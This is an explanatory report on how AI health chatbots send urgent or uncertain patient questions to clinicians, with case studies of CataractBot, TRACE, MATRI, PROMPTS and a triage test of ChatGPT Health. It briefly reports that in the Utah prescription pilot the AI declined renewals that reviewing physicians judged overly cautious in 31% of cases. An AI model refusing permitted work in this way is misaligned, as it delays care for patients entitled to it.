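# Routing uncertain questions from AI health chatbots to clinicians for later review

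## How a health chatbot hands questions to clinicians

A health chatbot answers patients' questions about symptoms, treatment and recovery. Newer ones run on a large language model, a program that learns statistical patterns from enormous amounts of text and uses them to write new text. These models write fluently on almost any medical topic, but they also hallucinate, which means they produce plausible statements that are false. Some hospitals therefore send some or all of the questions to doctors, nurses or trained staff, who check the chatbot's answers and correct the bad ones. This review is asynchronous, meaning that clinicians do it later, when they have time, rather than during the conversation.

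### One message, from arrival to reuse

CataractBot is a WhatsApp chatbot for people having cataract surgery at Sankara Eye Hospital in Bangalore, India. *Lessons from deploying HealthBots with experts-in-the-loop* (Ho and Jain) traces how the chatbot handles one message, from a patient asking when it is safe to wash their hair after the operation. *CataractBot* (Ramjee, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) explains how each step works.

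The message can be text or a voice note, in any of five languages. Software translates it into English if necessary. GPT-4, the OpenAI model inside CataractBot, then classifies it as a medical question, a logistical question, small talk or other. Hair washing is a medical matter, so the patient's own surgeon is responsible for checking the answer. A question about insurance would go to a patient coordinator, who handles scheduling and paperwork.

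Hospital staff have assembled a knowledge base of approved documents, including consent forms, pre- and post-operative guidelines and lists of common questions. GPT-4 answers from these documents rather than from its general training. The software splits them into passages and represents the meaning of each passage as a list of numbers. It converts the patient's question in the same way, finds the three passages closest to it in meaning, and instructs GPT-4 to write an answer from them. This method, called retrieval-augmented generation, bases answers on text that the hospital trusts, although the model can still misread a passage and the passage may be incomplete. If the passages do not contain an answer, the chatbot replies that it does not know.

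In this case they do have one, and the patient reads that hair washing is fine three days after surgery. A question mark beside the message shows that no doctor has checked it yet. An unchecked answer labeled this way is called a provisional answer.

Meanwhile, the surgeon's phone shows the question, the answer, some details about the patient and the source documents. The surgeon taps "Yes" or "No" to indicate whether the answer is accurate and complete. Tapping "Yes" would change the patient's question mark to a green tick. In this example the surgeon taps "No", and the patient sees a notice that the earlier answer was wrong and that a corrected one will follow. The surgeon can type a correction as rough as "2w". GPT-4 combines it with the first answer, and the patient receives a polished message, now with a green tick, that advises against hair washing for two weeks. The surgeon never sees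 the final wording, because the designers wanted to spare doctors a second round of checking.

Surgeons spend whole days in the operating theatre, so the software sends a question to a second doctor if the first hasn't replied after three hours. Either doctor can then settle it. If neither has replied after six hours, the software reminds both.

In the last stage, the system reuses corrected answers for other patients. At 8 pm each day, a senior cataract surgeon receives a spreadsheet of questions and corrected answers, decides which ones apply to patients in general, and edits the wording where necessary. At 3 am, the software adds the approved pairs to the knowledge base and instructs GPT-4 to prefer them over the older documents. When another patient asks whether they can use shampoo after surgery, the chatbot can give the answer a doctor has already verified.

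### The terms for what varies

Other services use the same stages but divide questions differently between the chatbot and clinicians. Deferral means handing a question to a clinician instead of relying on the chatbot's answer. A flagged question is one the system has marked for a clinician to review. Coverage is the share of questions the chatbot answers without a clinician, so a chatbot that receives 1,000 questions and flags 200 has a coverage of 80%. CataractBot's coverage of medical questions is zero because every one goes to a doctor, although the patient has usually read an answer long before the doctor reviews it.

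Triage means sorting cases by how urgently they need care. Under-triage rates a case as less urgent than it is, which delays treatment. Over-triage rates a case as more urgent than it is, which sends people with minor complaints to emergency departments or puts their messages ahead of others in a clinician's queue.

### Which answers a clinician checks, and when

CataractBot's clinicians check every medical and logistical answer after the patient has received it. Ramjee and colleagues found that patients waited an average of 12 seconds for the provisional answer. Verification took an average of 163 minutes, with a standard deviation of 172 minutes, so some patients waited far longer. One doctor estimated that checking takes 15 to 20 seconds per question. At 20 seconds each, a thousand answers would take doctors about five and a half hours. This figure rests on one doctor's estimate and is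 probably too low for a service whose answers often need rewriting, because typing a correction takes longer than tapping "Yes".

The weakness of this arrangement is the delay between the chatbot's answer and the clinician's check. A patient who reads "three days" on the evening after surgery has time to receive the correction, but there is less time to correct an answer about eye drops. One CataractBot user pointed out that the drops were due every two hours, so if a reply about them took longer than that, "the purpose is defeated".

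A hospital can have clinicians check every answer before it goes out. This prevents patients from acting on unchecked answers, but they all have to wait for a clinician. With the same doctors and working day, CataractBot's response time would have risen from 12 seconds to nearly three hours. Its designers rejected this arrangement after hospital staff warned that patients would phone repeatedly or search online instead.

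In two kinds of service already in use, patients wait for a clinician to review the AI's work. In the first, some American clinics use language models to draft replies to patients' messages, and a clinician edits and sends them. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that clinicians in these pilots needed to edit nearly all the drafts and that measured time savings were inconsistent. In the second, a pilot in Utah, the company Doctronic uses AI to process renewals of existing prescriptions. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* requires a licensed practitioner to authorise every request during the first phase.

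The remaining arrangement, checking only flagged questions, is the one that saves substantial clinician time. With 1,000 questions, a coverage of 80% and the same 20 seconds each, review time falls from five and a half hours to a little over one, though flagged questions are likely to take longer. Patients with routine questions get answers in seconds, and only those with flagged questions wait. But no clinician sees the other 800 answers, so if 3% of them are wrong, 24 patients get wrong answers that are never corrected. The safety of this arrangement therefore depends on how well the system chooses which questions to flag.

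In its 2024 field trial, ASHABot, a related chatbot for community health workers in India, sent nurse-midwives only the questions it could not answer. Ho and Jain describe the later, much larger service as having a pool of supervisors who receive every answer. Utah plans to move from full review towards partial review, but accounts of the next step differ. Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes physicians reviewing the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 retrospectively, with automatic escalation of complex cases. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes a second phase in which the company samples 10% of cases. Seven months after the partnership began, the pilot was still in its first phase.

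### Urgency, doubt and authority

A health chatbot can bring in a clinician for three different reasons, which discussions of "human oversight" tend to conflate. Each reason calls for a different response, so a system that treats them alike will handle at least one badly.

A patient with sudden pain after eye surgery needs care immediately, so a review that arrives in 163 minutes is too late, however careful the reviewer is. Urgency also has little to do with whether the chatbot is unsure. When a family member asked CataractBot what to do about pain after the operation, it clearly answered that the patient should report to the doctor immediately. None of CataractBot's four message categories is for emergencies, so the patient's protection in that exchange depended on the provisional answer rather than the later review.

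A chatbot may hand a question to a clinician because its answer is doubtful. Ho and Jain give the example of a patient who asks about doing pranayama, a yogic breathing practice, after surgery. The knowledge base does not cover it, so the chatbot replies that it does not know and a doctor answers later, with no harm from the delay. An empty search of the knowledge base is a crude confidence signal, meaning a measurement used to estimate how likely an answer is to be correct. A chatbot can also be too cautious. Fierce Healthcare reports that in the first five months of the Utah pilot, the AI declined to recommend renewal in 28% of cases, and the reviewing physicians judged 31% of those escalations overly cautious. Those physicians worked for Doctronic, and the sample was small.

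A question may also need records or authority that the chatbot lacks. One CataractBot user asked whether the coming operation would be under general or local anaesthesia. Answering that required the patient's file, but the designers had kept CataractBot separate from the hospital's records to protect privacy. About a tenth of all messages asked for updates of this kind, such as the time of surgery or discharge. In Utah, the physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals that the AI recommended, yet each one still needed a practitioner's authorisation. Even with a more accurate model, renewals would need that authorisation unless the rules changed.

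The distinction matters most when the system chooses who should receive the question. Any competent eye doctor can answer a question about pranayama, but a question that depends on the patient's history needs someone who has that history. In CataractBot, second-line reviewers verified 37.5% of the checked answers. They had often never met the patient and could give only general replies. One family member asked whether surgery could safely wait until February. The doctor's correction, "Please come and check", gave no useful answer and annoyed the family member, because the hospital had already examined the patient's eyes.

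A single message can raise all three problems. Suppose a patient writes, "I ran out of drops yesterday and now my eye hurts." The pain may be urgent, the renewal needs a prescriber, and the chatbot may be unsure whether one missed day matters. A system that checks only for uncertainty would put the whole message in the ordinary queue.

### From patient portals to a reusable platform

Long before chatbots could draft replies, clinicians were answering patients' written questions hours after they were sent. In the United States, federal incentives for electronic health records made secure messaging a standard feature of patient portals, the websites and apps where patients see their records. Guo and colleagues reviewed 366 studies and trace the spread of secure messaging from about 2010. They report that it is now the most used portal function. Message volume jumped during the COVID-19 pandemic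 and stayed high.

Clinicians did this work, often outside paid hours. One study in the review, of more than 1,700 physicians, linked messages that ask for medical advice to significantly more after-hours work. Others linked heavy message volume to burnout and less room for new patients. Medicare's administrators responded with billing codes for messages that require medical decisions and take more than five minutes of a clinician's time within a week. Researchers built programs to sort messages by urgency or topic, and in one live deployment automatic routing shortened response times and reduced the number of staff handling each message. From 2023 they added language models that draft replies. Portals therefore had sorting, drafting and delayed checking before the newer chatbots, which can answer the patient before the clinician opens the message.

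CataractBot's developers at Microsoft Research India turned it into an open-source platform, Build Your Own expert Bot. A hospital supplies its own documents and instructions, and the platform provides the WhatsApp connection, translation, speech and answer generation. Scheduled programs pass unanswered questions to senior experts, send reminders, email the spreadsheet of corrections and update the knowledge base. The platform's code page, *BYOeB*, lists the need for an expert to verify every response as a limitation. A hospital that wants to check only flagged questions must therefore add its own rule for choosing them.

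Microsoft's *HealthBots* page lists four services: CataractBot, ASHABot, OncoBot for cancer patients and DRBot for people with diabetic eye disease. According to Ho and Jain, more than 3,000 patients at three hospitals asked CataractBot over 10,000 questions in 9 to 12 months, and more than 20 doctors verified answers. ASHABot had reached more than 11,000 health workers and answered over 50,000 questions.

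### Public use and public attitudes

Most people who ask an AI about their health use a general chatbot with no clinician involved. The health policy organisation KFF (2026) surveyed 2,480 US adults in May 2026 and found that 29% use AI tools for health information at least monthly, up from 17% in June 2024. In a separate poll of 1,343 adults in February and March, KFF (2026) found that 32% had used AI for physical or mental health advice in the past year. Among these users, 65% said a major reason was that they wanted quick information or support. About one in five cited the cost of seeing a provider, and a similar share said they had no regular provider or could not get an appointment.

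Of the people who used AI for physical health advice, 42% did not follow up with a doctor. For mental health advice, the figure was well over half. A clinician would see these people's questions only if the chatbot had a review built in.

Many Americans also want a human to make the final check when AI is used in their care. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults in June 2026. Sixty per cent were uncomfortable with AI in their own care for tasks like diagnosis and treatment, and 30% were comfortable. Even for translation, the most widely accepted task, 52% wanted a human to do a final review and 26% would let AI work alone. A companion analysis, *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (Kikuchi, 2026), reports that 72% think it extremely or very important for a provider to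 tell them when it uses AI in their care. Pew asked about AI used by doctors and insurers, not about chatbots with delayed review, so its figures do not show whether patients would accept a three-hour wait for a human check. The KFF answers about speed suggest that many would not want to wait without some response in the meantime.

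## Finding emergencies that cannot wait for review

A health chatbot has to screen for emergencies before it queues a message for review, because urgent messages cannot wait hours for a clinician. The screen must not depend on how confident the model is in its answer. If a pregnant woman writes "Bleeding heavily since morning", the correct reply is to go to hospital now, and a language model can be nearly certain of that. A system that flags only doubtful answers would send the reply without alerting anyone, so no clinician would know if the woman had no transport or decided to wait.

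The Kenyan nonprofit Jacaranda Health runs PROMPTS, a text-message service for mothers, and has changed how it handles urgent messages. In an older interview with Dimagi, a software company, Jacaranda's directors said the program replied automatically to questions it had interpreted with at least 90% confidence. They used this mainly for danger signs, so that a mother writing at night would not have to wait for staff. If she said the reply had not helped, her message went to the top of the staff's list. Under that rule, the clearest emergencies were the least likely to reach a person first. NPR's *Can an AI chatbot save lives by answering texts about pregnancy?* (2026) reports that an urgent message now "bypasses all AI functionality" and goes straight to a special queue for nurses.

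A separate queue also keeps urgent messages out of the backlog. *How one SMS service keeps AI working for 4.4 million mothers* (Williams, 2026) reports that in 2024 Jacaranda noticed a small group of mothers who had each sent more than 100 questions in six months. Many were resending the same question because questions the model could not confidently answer were waiting for staff. Jacaranda retrained the model to answer questions on more topics itself, and response times fell.

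### Noora Health's first screen

Noora Health is a nonprofit that trains families in Indian hospitals to care for mothers and newborns, then supports them over WhatsApp after they go home. Its nurses answer more than 50,000 medical queries a month, according to *Auditable Emergency Triage for Maternal and Newborn Care in India* (Jagga, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026). Their most urgent task is to spot people who need in-person care immediately. An AI system helps the nurses find these urgent messages but never writes to patients.

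The first version of Noora's system gave a language model each message and a list of danger signs. The model labeled the message as an emergency or not and wrote out its reasoning. *Script Gap* (Khullar, Desai and colleagues, 2025) includes a prompt for a similar task that biases the model towards caution by telling it to choose "Emergency" whenever it is unsure between that label and "Insufficient Information". Noora also tuned its first system to catch as many emergencies as possible, since a missed one does more harm than a false alarm.

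At Noora's message volume, false alarms became a problem, and their causes were hard to find because staff had to read the model's reasoning one message at a time. The list of danger signs also left out much of what clinicians consider. For example, a fever that is an emergency in a newborn usually isn't one in an older child. Nurses had learned such distinctions through training and practice, but no one had written them down for the model. Changing the prompt to fix one kind of error risked causing another, so every change required a full re-evaluation.

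### How TRACE divides the work

In June 2026 Noora replaced this system with TRACE, which uses a language model to interpret each message and written rules to decide whether it is an emergency. If a woman writes "bachcha move nahi kar raha" (Hindi in Roman letters for "the baby is not moving"), Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash translates the message into English. A language model then matches it to a standard symptom, here reduced fetal movement, using a vocabulary in which Noora's clinicians have mapped 745 everyday phrasings to 184 symptoms. The model also picks out any context in the message, such as the stage of pregnancy or the baby's age.

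Ordinary software then applies the clinicians' rules to the symptom, the context and the patient's stored profile. For example, reduced fetal movement triggers an alert only after the first three months of pregnancy. The clinicians initially wrote 231 rules. 141 apply to a symptom on its own, such as a seizure, and the other 90 require a second symptom or a particular context. Burning urination during pregnancy, for instance, triggers an alert only if the woman also has a fever.

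A nurse sees the alert beside the message and either refers the patient for immediate care or overrides the label. Nurses can also mark an emergency that the screen missed. Because TRACE records each step, staff can see where an error arose and who should fix it. One message was about a pregnant woman whose blood pressure had risen to 167. The model correctly extracted severe hypertension, but the rule covered only women already enrolled as high-risk, so no alert appeared. Clinicians can fix that by widening the rule. In another case, a woman asked what to do about swelling on her unborn baby's lungs, and the model recorded breathing difficulty in the mother, which caused a false alarm for the engineers to fix.

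Clinicians have added 48 rules since the launch without having to rerun the evaluation. This makes corrections faster, but a new rule can be too broad. One existing rule raised a false alarm for a woman who was still bleeding a month after a caesarean, because it applied to any prolonged bleeding after birth.

### TRACE's results on the test set and in use

Jagga and colleagues tested the systems on 427 real queries, 147 of which Noora's clinicians had judged to be emergencies. Recall, also called sensitivity, is the share of real emergencies that a system catches. Precision is the share of its alerts that are real emergencies. The counts below are calculated from the published recall and precision.

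| System | Emergencies caught, of 147 | False alarms, of 280 other queries | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First system: model with danger signs | 83 | 44 | 56.5% | 65.4% |
| Model with the written rules in its prompt | 123 | 87 | 83.7% | 58.6% |
| TRACE | 119 | 73 | 81.0% | 62.0% |

The written rules account for most of the improvement. A model given the rules in its prompt did about as well as TRACE, with a difference within the margin of error. TRACE adds a record that staff can trace and correct, but it costs about one and a half times as much per query. It also raised more false alarms on this test than the system it replaced, even though false alarms were one reason for the replacement. Some errors may reflect disagreement about what counts as an emergency. Two clinicians independently labeled the full set of 769 queries and agreed on 83% of them, and the senior clinician's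 label settled the rest.

In live use, TRACE has screened 152,421 queries and flagged 28,535 (18.7%) as emergencies. Nurses marked 17.8% of the flagged queries as over-escalations, Noora's term for over-triage. That is about 5,080 false alarms, or 3.3% of all queries.

This is much better than the test result, where 38% of alerts were false. Part of the difference must be that everyday messages are easier to classify, because TRACE wrongly flagged 26% of the non-emergencies in the test but flagged less than 19% of all messages in live use. Nurses may also leave some false alarms unmarked. Jagga and colleagues acknowledge that nurses working under time pressure make mistakes when they correct labels, and Noora is setting up a process to check those corrections.

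The evidence on missed emergencies is weaker. Jagga and colleagues report that nurses "did not report more missed emergencies than before", but they give no number or rate. A miss enters the record only if a nurse notices it among the 123,886 unflagged queries and marks it. If every alert the nurses did not overrule was a real emergency, and TRACE caught 81% of emergencies as it did in the test, it would have missed about 5,500. The true number could be far lower if everyday messages are easier than those in the test, but finding out would require clinicians to check a random sample of unflagged queries.

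At Noora, a nurse still answers the messages that the screen doesn't flag, so missing an emergency usually delays the nurse's response. In a service where the chatbot answers those messages itself, a clinician might never see the patient's question.

### MATRI's triage by stage of pregnancy

MATRI, another maternal-health chatbot for India, answers patients itself. *Developing and evaluating a chatbot to support maternal health care* (Jha, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes a screen that runs before the language model writes anything. The screen's first layer uses no large language model, which keeps it fast and makes its errors easier to predict.

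The software first works out whether the message concerns a pregnancy, a recent birth or a newborn. It uses the patient's record if there is one and otherwise searches for phrases such as "weeks pregnant" or "C-section". If it finds nothing, it assumes the user is pregnant. It then looks for explicit signs of a crisis, including heavy bleeding, seizures, suicidal thoughts and domestic violence. It checks the 50 characters before each sign for words like "no" and "without", so that "no heavy bleeding" doesn't raise an alarm.

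Patients often describe symptoms in ways that no fixed pattern covers, so when no pattern matches, the software compares the meaning of the message with 22 descriptions of emergency symptoms. It treats the message as an immediate emergency if the similarity score is above 0.50, and as a case for same-day care if the score is above 0.30 and up to 0.50. In both cases the patient receives a reply that experts wrote in advance. All other messages go to the language model, which can still advise urgent care in its answer.

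The same symptom can need a different response during pregnancy than after birth. MATRI classifies a severe headache with changes in vision as a crisis during pregnancy, when it can be a sign of dangerously high blood pressure, but as a same-day problem after birth. MATRI uses three levels of urgency, which makes its results hard to compare with TRACE's yes-or-no decision or with the four levels used in a study of messages from the website HealthCareMagic. MATRI classifies "baby moving less than usual" as a same-day problem, while TRACE classifies it as an emergency from the second trimester onwards.

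Jha and colleagues tested MATRI on 150 cases that experts designed, 90 of which needed immediate or same-day care. MATRI caught 78 of the 90, a recall of 86.7%, and raised false alarms on 9 of the other 60. It caught 95.6% of immediate emergencies and 77.8% of same-day ones, which made up 10 of its 12 misses. MATRI was counted as advising urgent care if either the first layer or the language model did, so the first layer alone may catch fewer cases.

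The test on real questions provides much less evidence about recall. MATRI sent a prewritten reply to only 17 of 781 questions from users in India. Four of these replies were emergency referrals, and experts judged all four correct. The other 13 were refusals of questions the software classified as out of scope, including one vague description of pain that experts thought might be a crisis. The experts in this check did not look for emergencies among the remaining 764 questions. These questions probably included few emergencies, because the platform had collected them as suggestions for future development and could not answer them at the time.

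### Missed emergencies and false alarms per 10,000 messages

MATRI caught 78 emergencies and raised nine false alarms, but 60% of the benchmark cases were emergencies. The proportion is far lower in most services, so the same error rates would produce more false alarms for each emergency caught. Jacaranda's directors told Dimagi that two or three of every 100 questions to PROMPTS were urgent.

Specificity is the share of non-emergencies that a screen correctly leaves unflagged. MATRI's specificity was 85% (51 of 60).

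Missed emergencies = messages × emergency rate × (1 − sensitivity)

False alarms = messages × (1 − emergency rate) × (1 − specificity)

If 3% of 10,000 messages are emergencies, there are 300 emergencies and 9,700 other messages. A screen with MATRI's sensitivity of 86.7% and specificity of 85% would catch 260 of the emergencies, miss 40, and raise 1,455 false alarms. Nurses would receive 1,715 alerts, about one in seven of them for a real emergency.

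The table shows how the result changes under other assumptions. The second and third rows describe hypothetical screens.

| Emergency rate | Sensitivity | Specificity | Missed emergencies | False alarms | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 86.7% | 85% | 40 | 1,455 | 15% |
| 3% | 95% | 70% | 15 | 2,910 | 9% |
| 3% | 86.7% | 95% | 40 | 485 | 35% |
| 15% | 86.7% | 85% | 200 | 1,275 | 50% |

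Moving from the first row to the second catches 25 more emergencies and adds 1,455 false alarms, or about 58 for each extra emergency. Many clinicians would accept that trade if each alert took a few seconds to dismiss. It is harder to justify if alerts go straight to patients, who may make a long, expensive and unnecessary trip to hospital. Too many alerts for the nurses can also defeat the purpose by making real emergencies wait behind false ones.

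The last row uses the same screen as the first, but emergencies are more common, which raises the share of alerts that are real to half. Precision measured on a benchmark full of emergencies is therefore a poor guide to how often a nurse who checks an alert will find a real emergency.

### PROMPTS at 15,000 questions a day

The PROMPTS service had reached 4.4 million mothers in four African countries by November 2026, according to Williams. MIT Solve's *PROMPTS* says the system is built on Gemma, a Google model, and that it answers common questions automatically and connects higher-risk ones to nurses. NPR reports that it receives 15,000 questions a day and flags about 7% of them, or roughly 1,050, as potentially urgent. A nurse can look at the mother's earlier questions and call her.

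If two or three in every 100 questions are still urgent, at most 450 of those daily alerts are real and at least 600 are false alarms. Jacaranda employs 18 nurses to cover the service day and night. If six are on duty at a time, each would receive about seven alerts an hour, as well as the non-urgent questions the model cannot answer. Jacaranda Health's *2 million mothers* reported a response time of under 15 minutes for high-priority cases, but the service then handled about 5,000 messages a day, a third of its current volume.

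IDRC's *Scaling up health-care access for pregnant women and mothers using artificial intelligence* describes a woman in the last months of pregnancy who wrote to PROMPTS about headaches, swollen legs and abdominal cramps. It advised her to drink more water, raise her legs and go to a health centre if she started bleeding, and someone from the service later called her. IDRC, a Canadian funder of the project, presents this as a success. But headaches and swollen legs can also be early signs of pre-eclampsia, a life-threatening condition, and a short text message may not contain enough information to rule it out.

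The screen also has to keep running at normal speed. Williams reports that in Ghana, PROMPTS's response time rose from under 2 seconds to as much as 45 seconds over a month, while the standard outage monitors detected nothing. About 5% of the 27,000 mothers there had no pregnancy status on record, and the software kept trying to process their incomplete files. Jacaranda found the fault because it tracked response times continuously.

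PROMPTS has stronger evidence of benefit than most such services. IPA's *The Impact of a Digital Health Platform on Maternal and Newborn Care* describes a randomized trial with 6,139 women from 40 health facilities. Women at the facilities that offered PROMPTS knew more about danger signs in pregnancy and attended more of the recommended visits. However, the trial did not measure how many urgent messages the service's emergency screen missed.

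### The ChatGPT Health test

The most widely reported test of AI triage in 2026 was of ChatGPT Health, a health feature for the general public that operated without nurses. OpenAI launched it on 7 January. Within days, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues had given it 960 prompts, and they published the results in *Nature Medicine* as *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026).

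The researchers wrote two versions of each of 30 medical scenarios, one with only symptoms and history, and one that also included findings such as test results. They varied each of these 60 vignettes in 16 ways by changing the patient's race and sex, adding obstacles to care, or adding a remark such as a friend's reassurance that it was nothing serious. ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels: stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now. Three physicians had set the correct level for each vignette, or two acceptable levels for borderline cases.

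Of the 64 responses to clear emergencies, 33 (52%) under-triaged the patient, all by advising a doctor's visit within 24 to 48 hours. Of the 128 responses to clearly non-urgent cases, 83 (65%) over-triaged the patient, though none sent the patient to an emergency department. In borderline cases, a remark from family or friends raised the share of responses with a changed recommendation from 3% to 13%.

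The 52% figure comes from only four vignettes, which cover a severe asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a separate set of 128 responses about stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta, ChatGPT Health never under-triaged. It therefore recognized textbook emergencies but had trouble with conditions that become dangerous as they progress.

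Its explanations also support keeping urgency separate from the rest of the answer, because it could identify the relevant fact and still choose the wrong level of urgency. In the asthma case, it identified a raised carbon dioxide level as an early sign that the patient was not breathing well enough, but advised against immediate care partly because the patient could still speak in full sentences.

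Ramaswamy and colleagues found a similar problem with the banner that directs people in crisis to a suicide hotline. One patient wrote that they had thought about taking a lot of pills. The banner appeared in all 16 responses when the message contained only symptoms and history, and in none of the 16 when the message also contained normal test results. The test results were irrelevant to the danger, and a rule to show the banner whenever a message mentions suicidal thoughts would have avoided the inconsistency.

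OpenAI welcomed the research but objected to the method, according to DHInsights. The company said that ChatGPT Health is meant for conversations in which users answer follow-up questions with more details. The researchers replied that their vignettes were clearer than what real patients write, so ChatGPT Health was unlikely to do better in real use.

Independent researchers raised a more detailed objection. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave the basic versions of the same 60 vignettes to six leading models, though not to ChatGPT Health itself. The under-triage rate on the four emergency vignettes changed a great deal when the researchers varied the wording of the case and the form of the answer.

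| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Emergency under-triage |
|---|---|---|
| Original | One of four letters, with explanation | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 35% |
| Rewritten in a patient's style | Free text | 50% |
| Rewritten in a patient's style | One of four letters only | 21% |

In the patient-style free-text answers, every under-triaged case was advised to get care the same day, often with the instruction to go to the emergency department if a glucose reading was high or symptoms returned. Two language models graded this advice as one level too low. A physician who reviewed a sample considered most of the advice safe and disagreed that the asthma patient had to go to an emergency department immediately. The headline figure of 52% is therefore a poor estimate of how often chatbots miss emergencies in general.

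For a service with nurses, the forced choice is closer to the real task than Fraile Navarro and colleagues' criticism might suggest, because the service must either put a message in the urgent queue or leave it out. Conditional advice such as "go now if your glucose is above 250" does not settle where the message should go. Across all 60 vignettes, the models were also more accurate when they answered patient-style messages with a single letter (84.4%) than in free text (78.7%). Designers who use a language model as a screen should probably ask it for an urgency level directly rather than infer one from its advice. Asking directly would not have solved the asthma case that lacked test results, which the models sent to the emergency department in only 2 of 12 single-letter answers.

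OpenAI's point about conversation depends on what users disclose. Lin's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* describes a British study in which 1,298 adults worked through medical scenarios with either a chatbot or a source of their choice, usually a search engine. The chatbot users chose the right next step no more often than the others. Riddle's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026) reports that two participants described the same life-threatening condition. One wrote "the worst headache I've ever had" and was told to go to the emergency room. The other left that phrase out and was told to take aspirin and stay home. OpenAI replied that the study had used an older version of ChatGPT.

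### Anchoring on the first complaint

Follow-up questions help only if the model changes its assessment when it gets the answers. Srirag, Zhao and colleagues tested this in September 2026 in *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*. They used 425 conversations between emergency nurses and patients that language models had generated from real hospital records, and another 50 that clinicians had written. Six models rated the patient's urgency on a five-level scale at five points in each conversation. The first rating came after four turns, when the patient had stated the chief complaint, or main reason for coming.

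The researchers scored agreement with the correct ratings on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Given a complete written record, the models scored between 0.59 and 0.70. They scored lower at every point in the conversations, and did not improve significantly as the conversations went on. When the researchers deleted later turns, the ratings barely changed. When they deleted the chief complaint, the scores shifted and stayed that way. When they moved the complaint to the end, the scores returned to normal once it appeared, which suggests that the models rely on the complaint itself and not just on whatever comes first.

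In another test, the models could choose when to commit to a rating. They usually did so by the middle of the conversation, while three expert clinicians tended to wait longer. On the same 50 generated conversations, the clinicians scored between 0.887 and 0.943, and the best model scored 0.295. Two of the models could identify the warning signs in the later turns, which were more numerous in the more urgent cases. But in the four models where the researchers could measure it, the probability assigned to the correct rating fell as the conversation went on. Turning on extended reasoning generally did not help.

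Nurse interviews in an emergency department differ from text messages to a chatbot, and most of these conversations were synthetic. Still, the result suggests that a woman who first asks about back pain and mentions bleeding three messages later may get a rating that reflects only the back pain. A screen can reduce that risk by checking each new message separately, as TRACE does, so that a symptom like severe bleeding triggers an alert whenever it appears. This does not help with emergencies that depend on a combination of symptoms. If a pregnant woman reports burning urination in one message and a fever in the next, the screen could miss the connection unless it carries the first symptom forward. Noora's nurses are trained to ask for missing details, but TRACE does not yet do so.

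## Detecting answers and questions that need a clinician

After the emergency screen removes urgent messages, a service that sends only some questions to clinicians has to choose which ones. Most methods score each answer and flag the question when the score is low. But some failures come from the question itself, when a patient leaves out a vital detail or assumes something false, and these need different checks.

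A score can be useful in two ways. It can rank right answers above wrong ones, which researchers measure with the AUROC: the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 1 is a perfect ranking, and 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. A score can also be well calibrated, so that answers given 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. To measure calibration, researchers usually sort answers into ten bands of confidence and find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band. They then average the gaps, weighting each band by the number of answers in it:

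Expected calibration error = Σ (answers in band ÷ all answers) × |accuracy in band − average confidence in band|

Ranking matters more than calibration for choosing which questions to flag. Suppose a model is wrong half the time, and assigns 99% confidence to every right answer and 98% to every wrong one. Its scores are very poorly calibrated, but they rank every right answer above every wrong one, so the service could catch every error by flagging answers that score below 98.5%. Calibration matters when someone reads the score as a probability, for instance to estimate how many errors remain among the answers nobody checks.

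### The model's stated confidence

The simplest confidence signal is a score that the model gives with its answer when prompted. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2024 test in which nine models answered 2,522 US medical licensing questions and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Typical ratings were between 90 and 100, even for wrong answers, and the AUROC for distinguishing right answers from wrong ones was between 0.51 and 0.70. At the best cut-off for GPT-3.5, 91% of its wrong answers still counted as confident.

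Some newer models are better calibrated. Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Fails*, tested five models on 500 questions from Indian medical entrance exams. GPT-5's stated confidence averaged 81%, and it answered 83% of the questions correctly. Mistral-7B, a small open model, averaged 99% confidence but answered only half correctly. A service therefore has to measure calibration on the model it uses. Warnings in the prompt that clinical details might be missing lowered average confidence by only about four percentage points at most.

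The researchers then replaced the right option in each question with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". GPT-5 chose that option only 19.2% of the time and otherwise picked a wrong treatment or diagnosis. The best model, GPT-4o, chose it 38.2% of the time. The test is a little unfair, because the questions kept all their clinical details and lacked only the right answer, but GPT-5 still had a way to decline when it picked a wrong one.

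GPT-5's stated confidence was more informative than its choice of option. Its average confidence fell to 69%, and wrong answers given with high confidence (about 80% or more) made up only 18.6% of all cases. Flagging every answer below that level would have caught about three-quarters of the wrong answers. It would also have flagged many right answers to the ordinary questions, where average confidence was barely above 80%.

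A model's stated confidence may be least useful on the questions where a clinician's help matters most. *Just how sure are you?* (2026) describes a method for improving the stated confidence of two small models that answer questions about medical images. On questions that needed several steps of clinical reasoning, the stated confidence still could not separate right answers from wrong ones.

### Token probabilities

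A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every possible next token. In a multiple-choice exam, the probability of the letter it picks is a natural measure of confidence. A choice of "C" is less uncertain if the model gives "C" 97% than if it gives "C" 40% and "B" 35%.

Bentegeac and colleagues found that this probability distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence did for all nine models, with an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.87. GPT-4o was right 98% of the time above the best cut-off and 66% of the time below it. That cut-off rounded to 100%, so even a probability slightly below 100% was a warning. The probability was less useful for some small models in other languages. On licensing questions from mainland China, the AUROC for Phi-3-Mini was only 0.56, which is a concern for services whose patients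 write in several languages.

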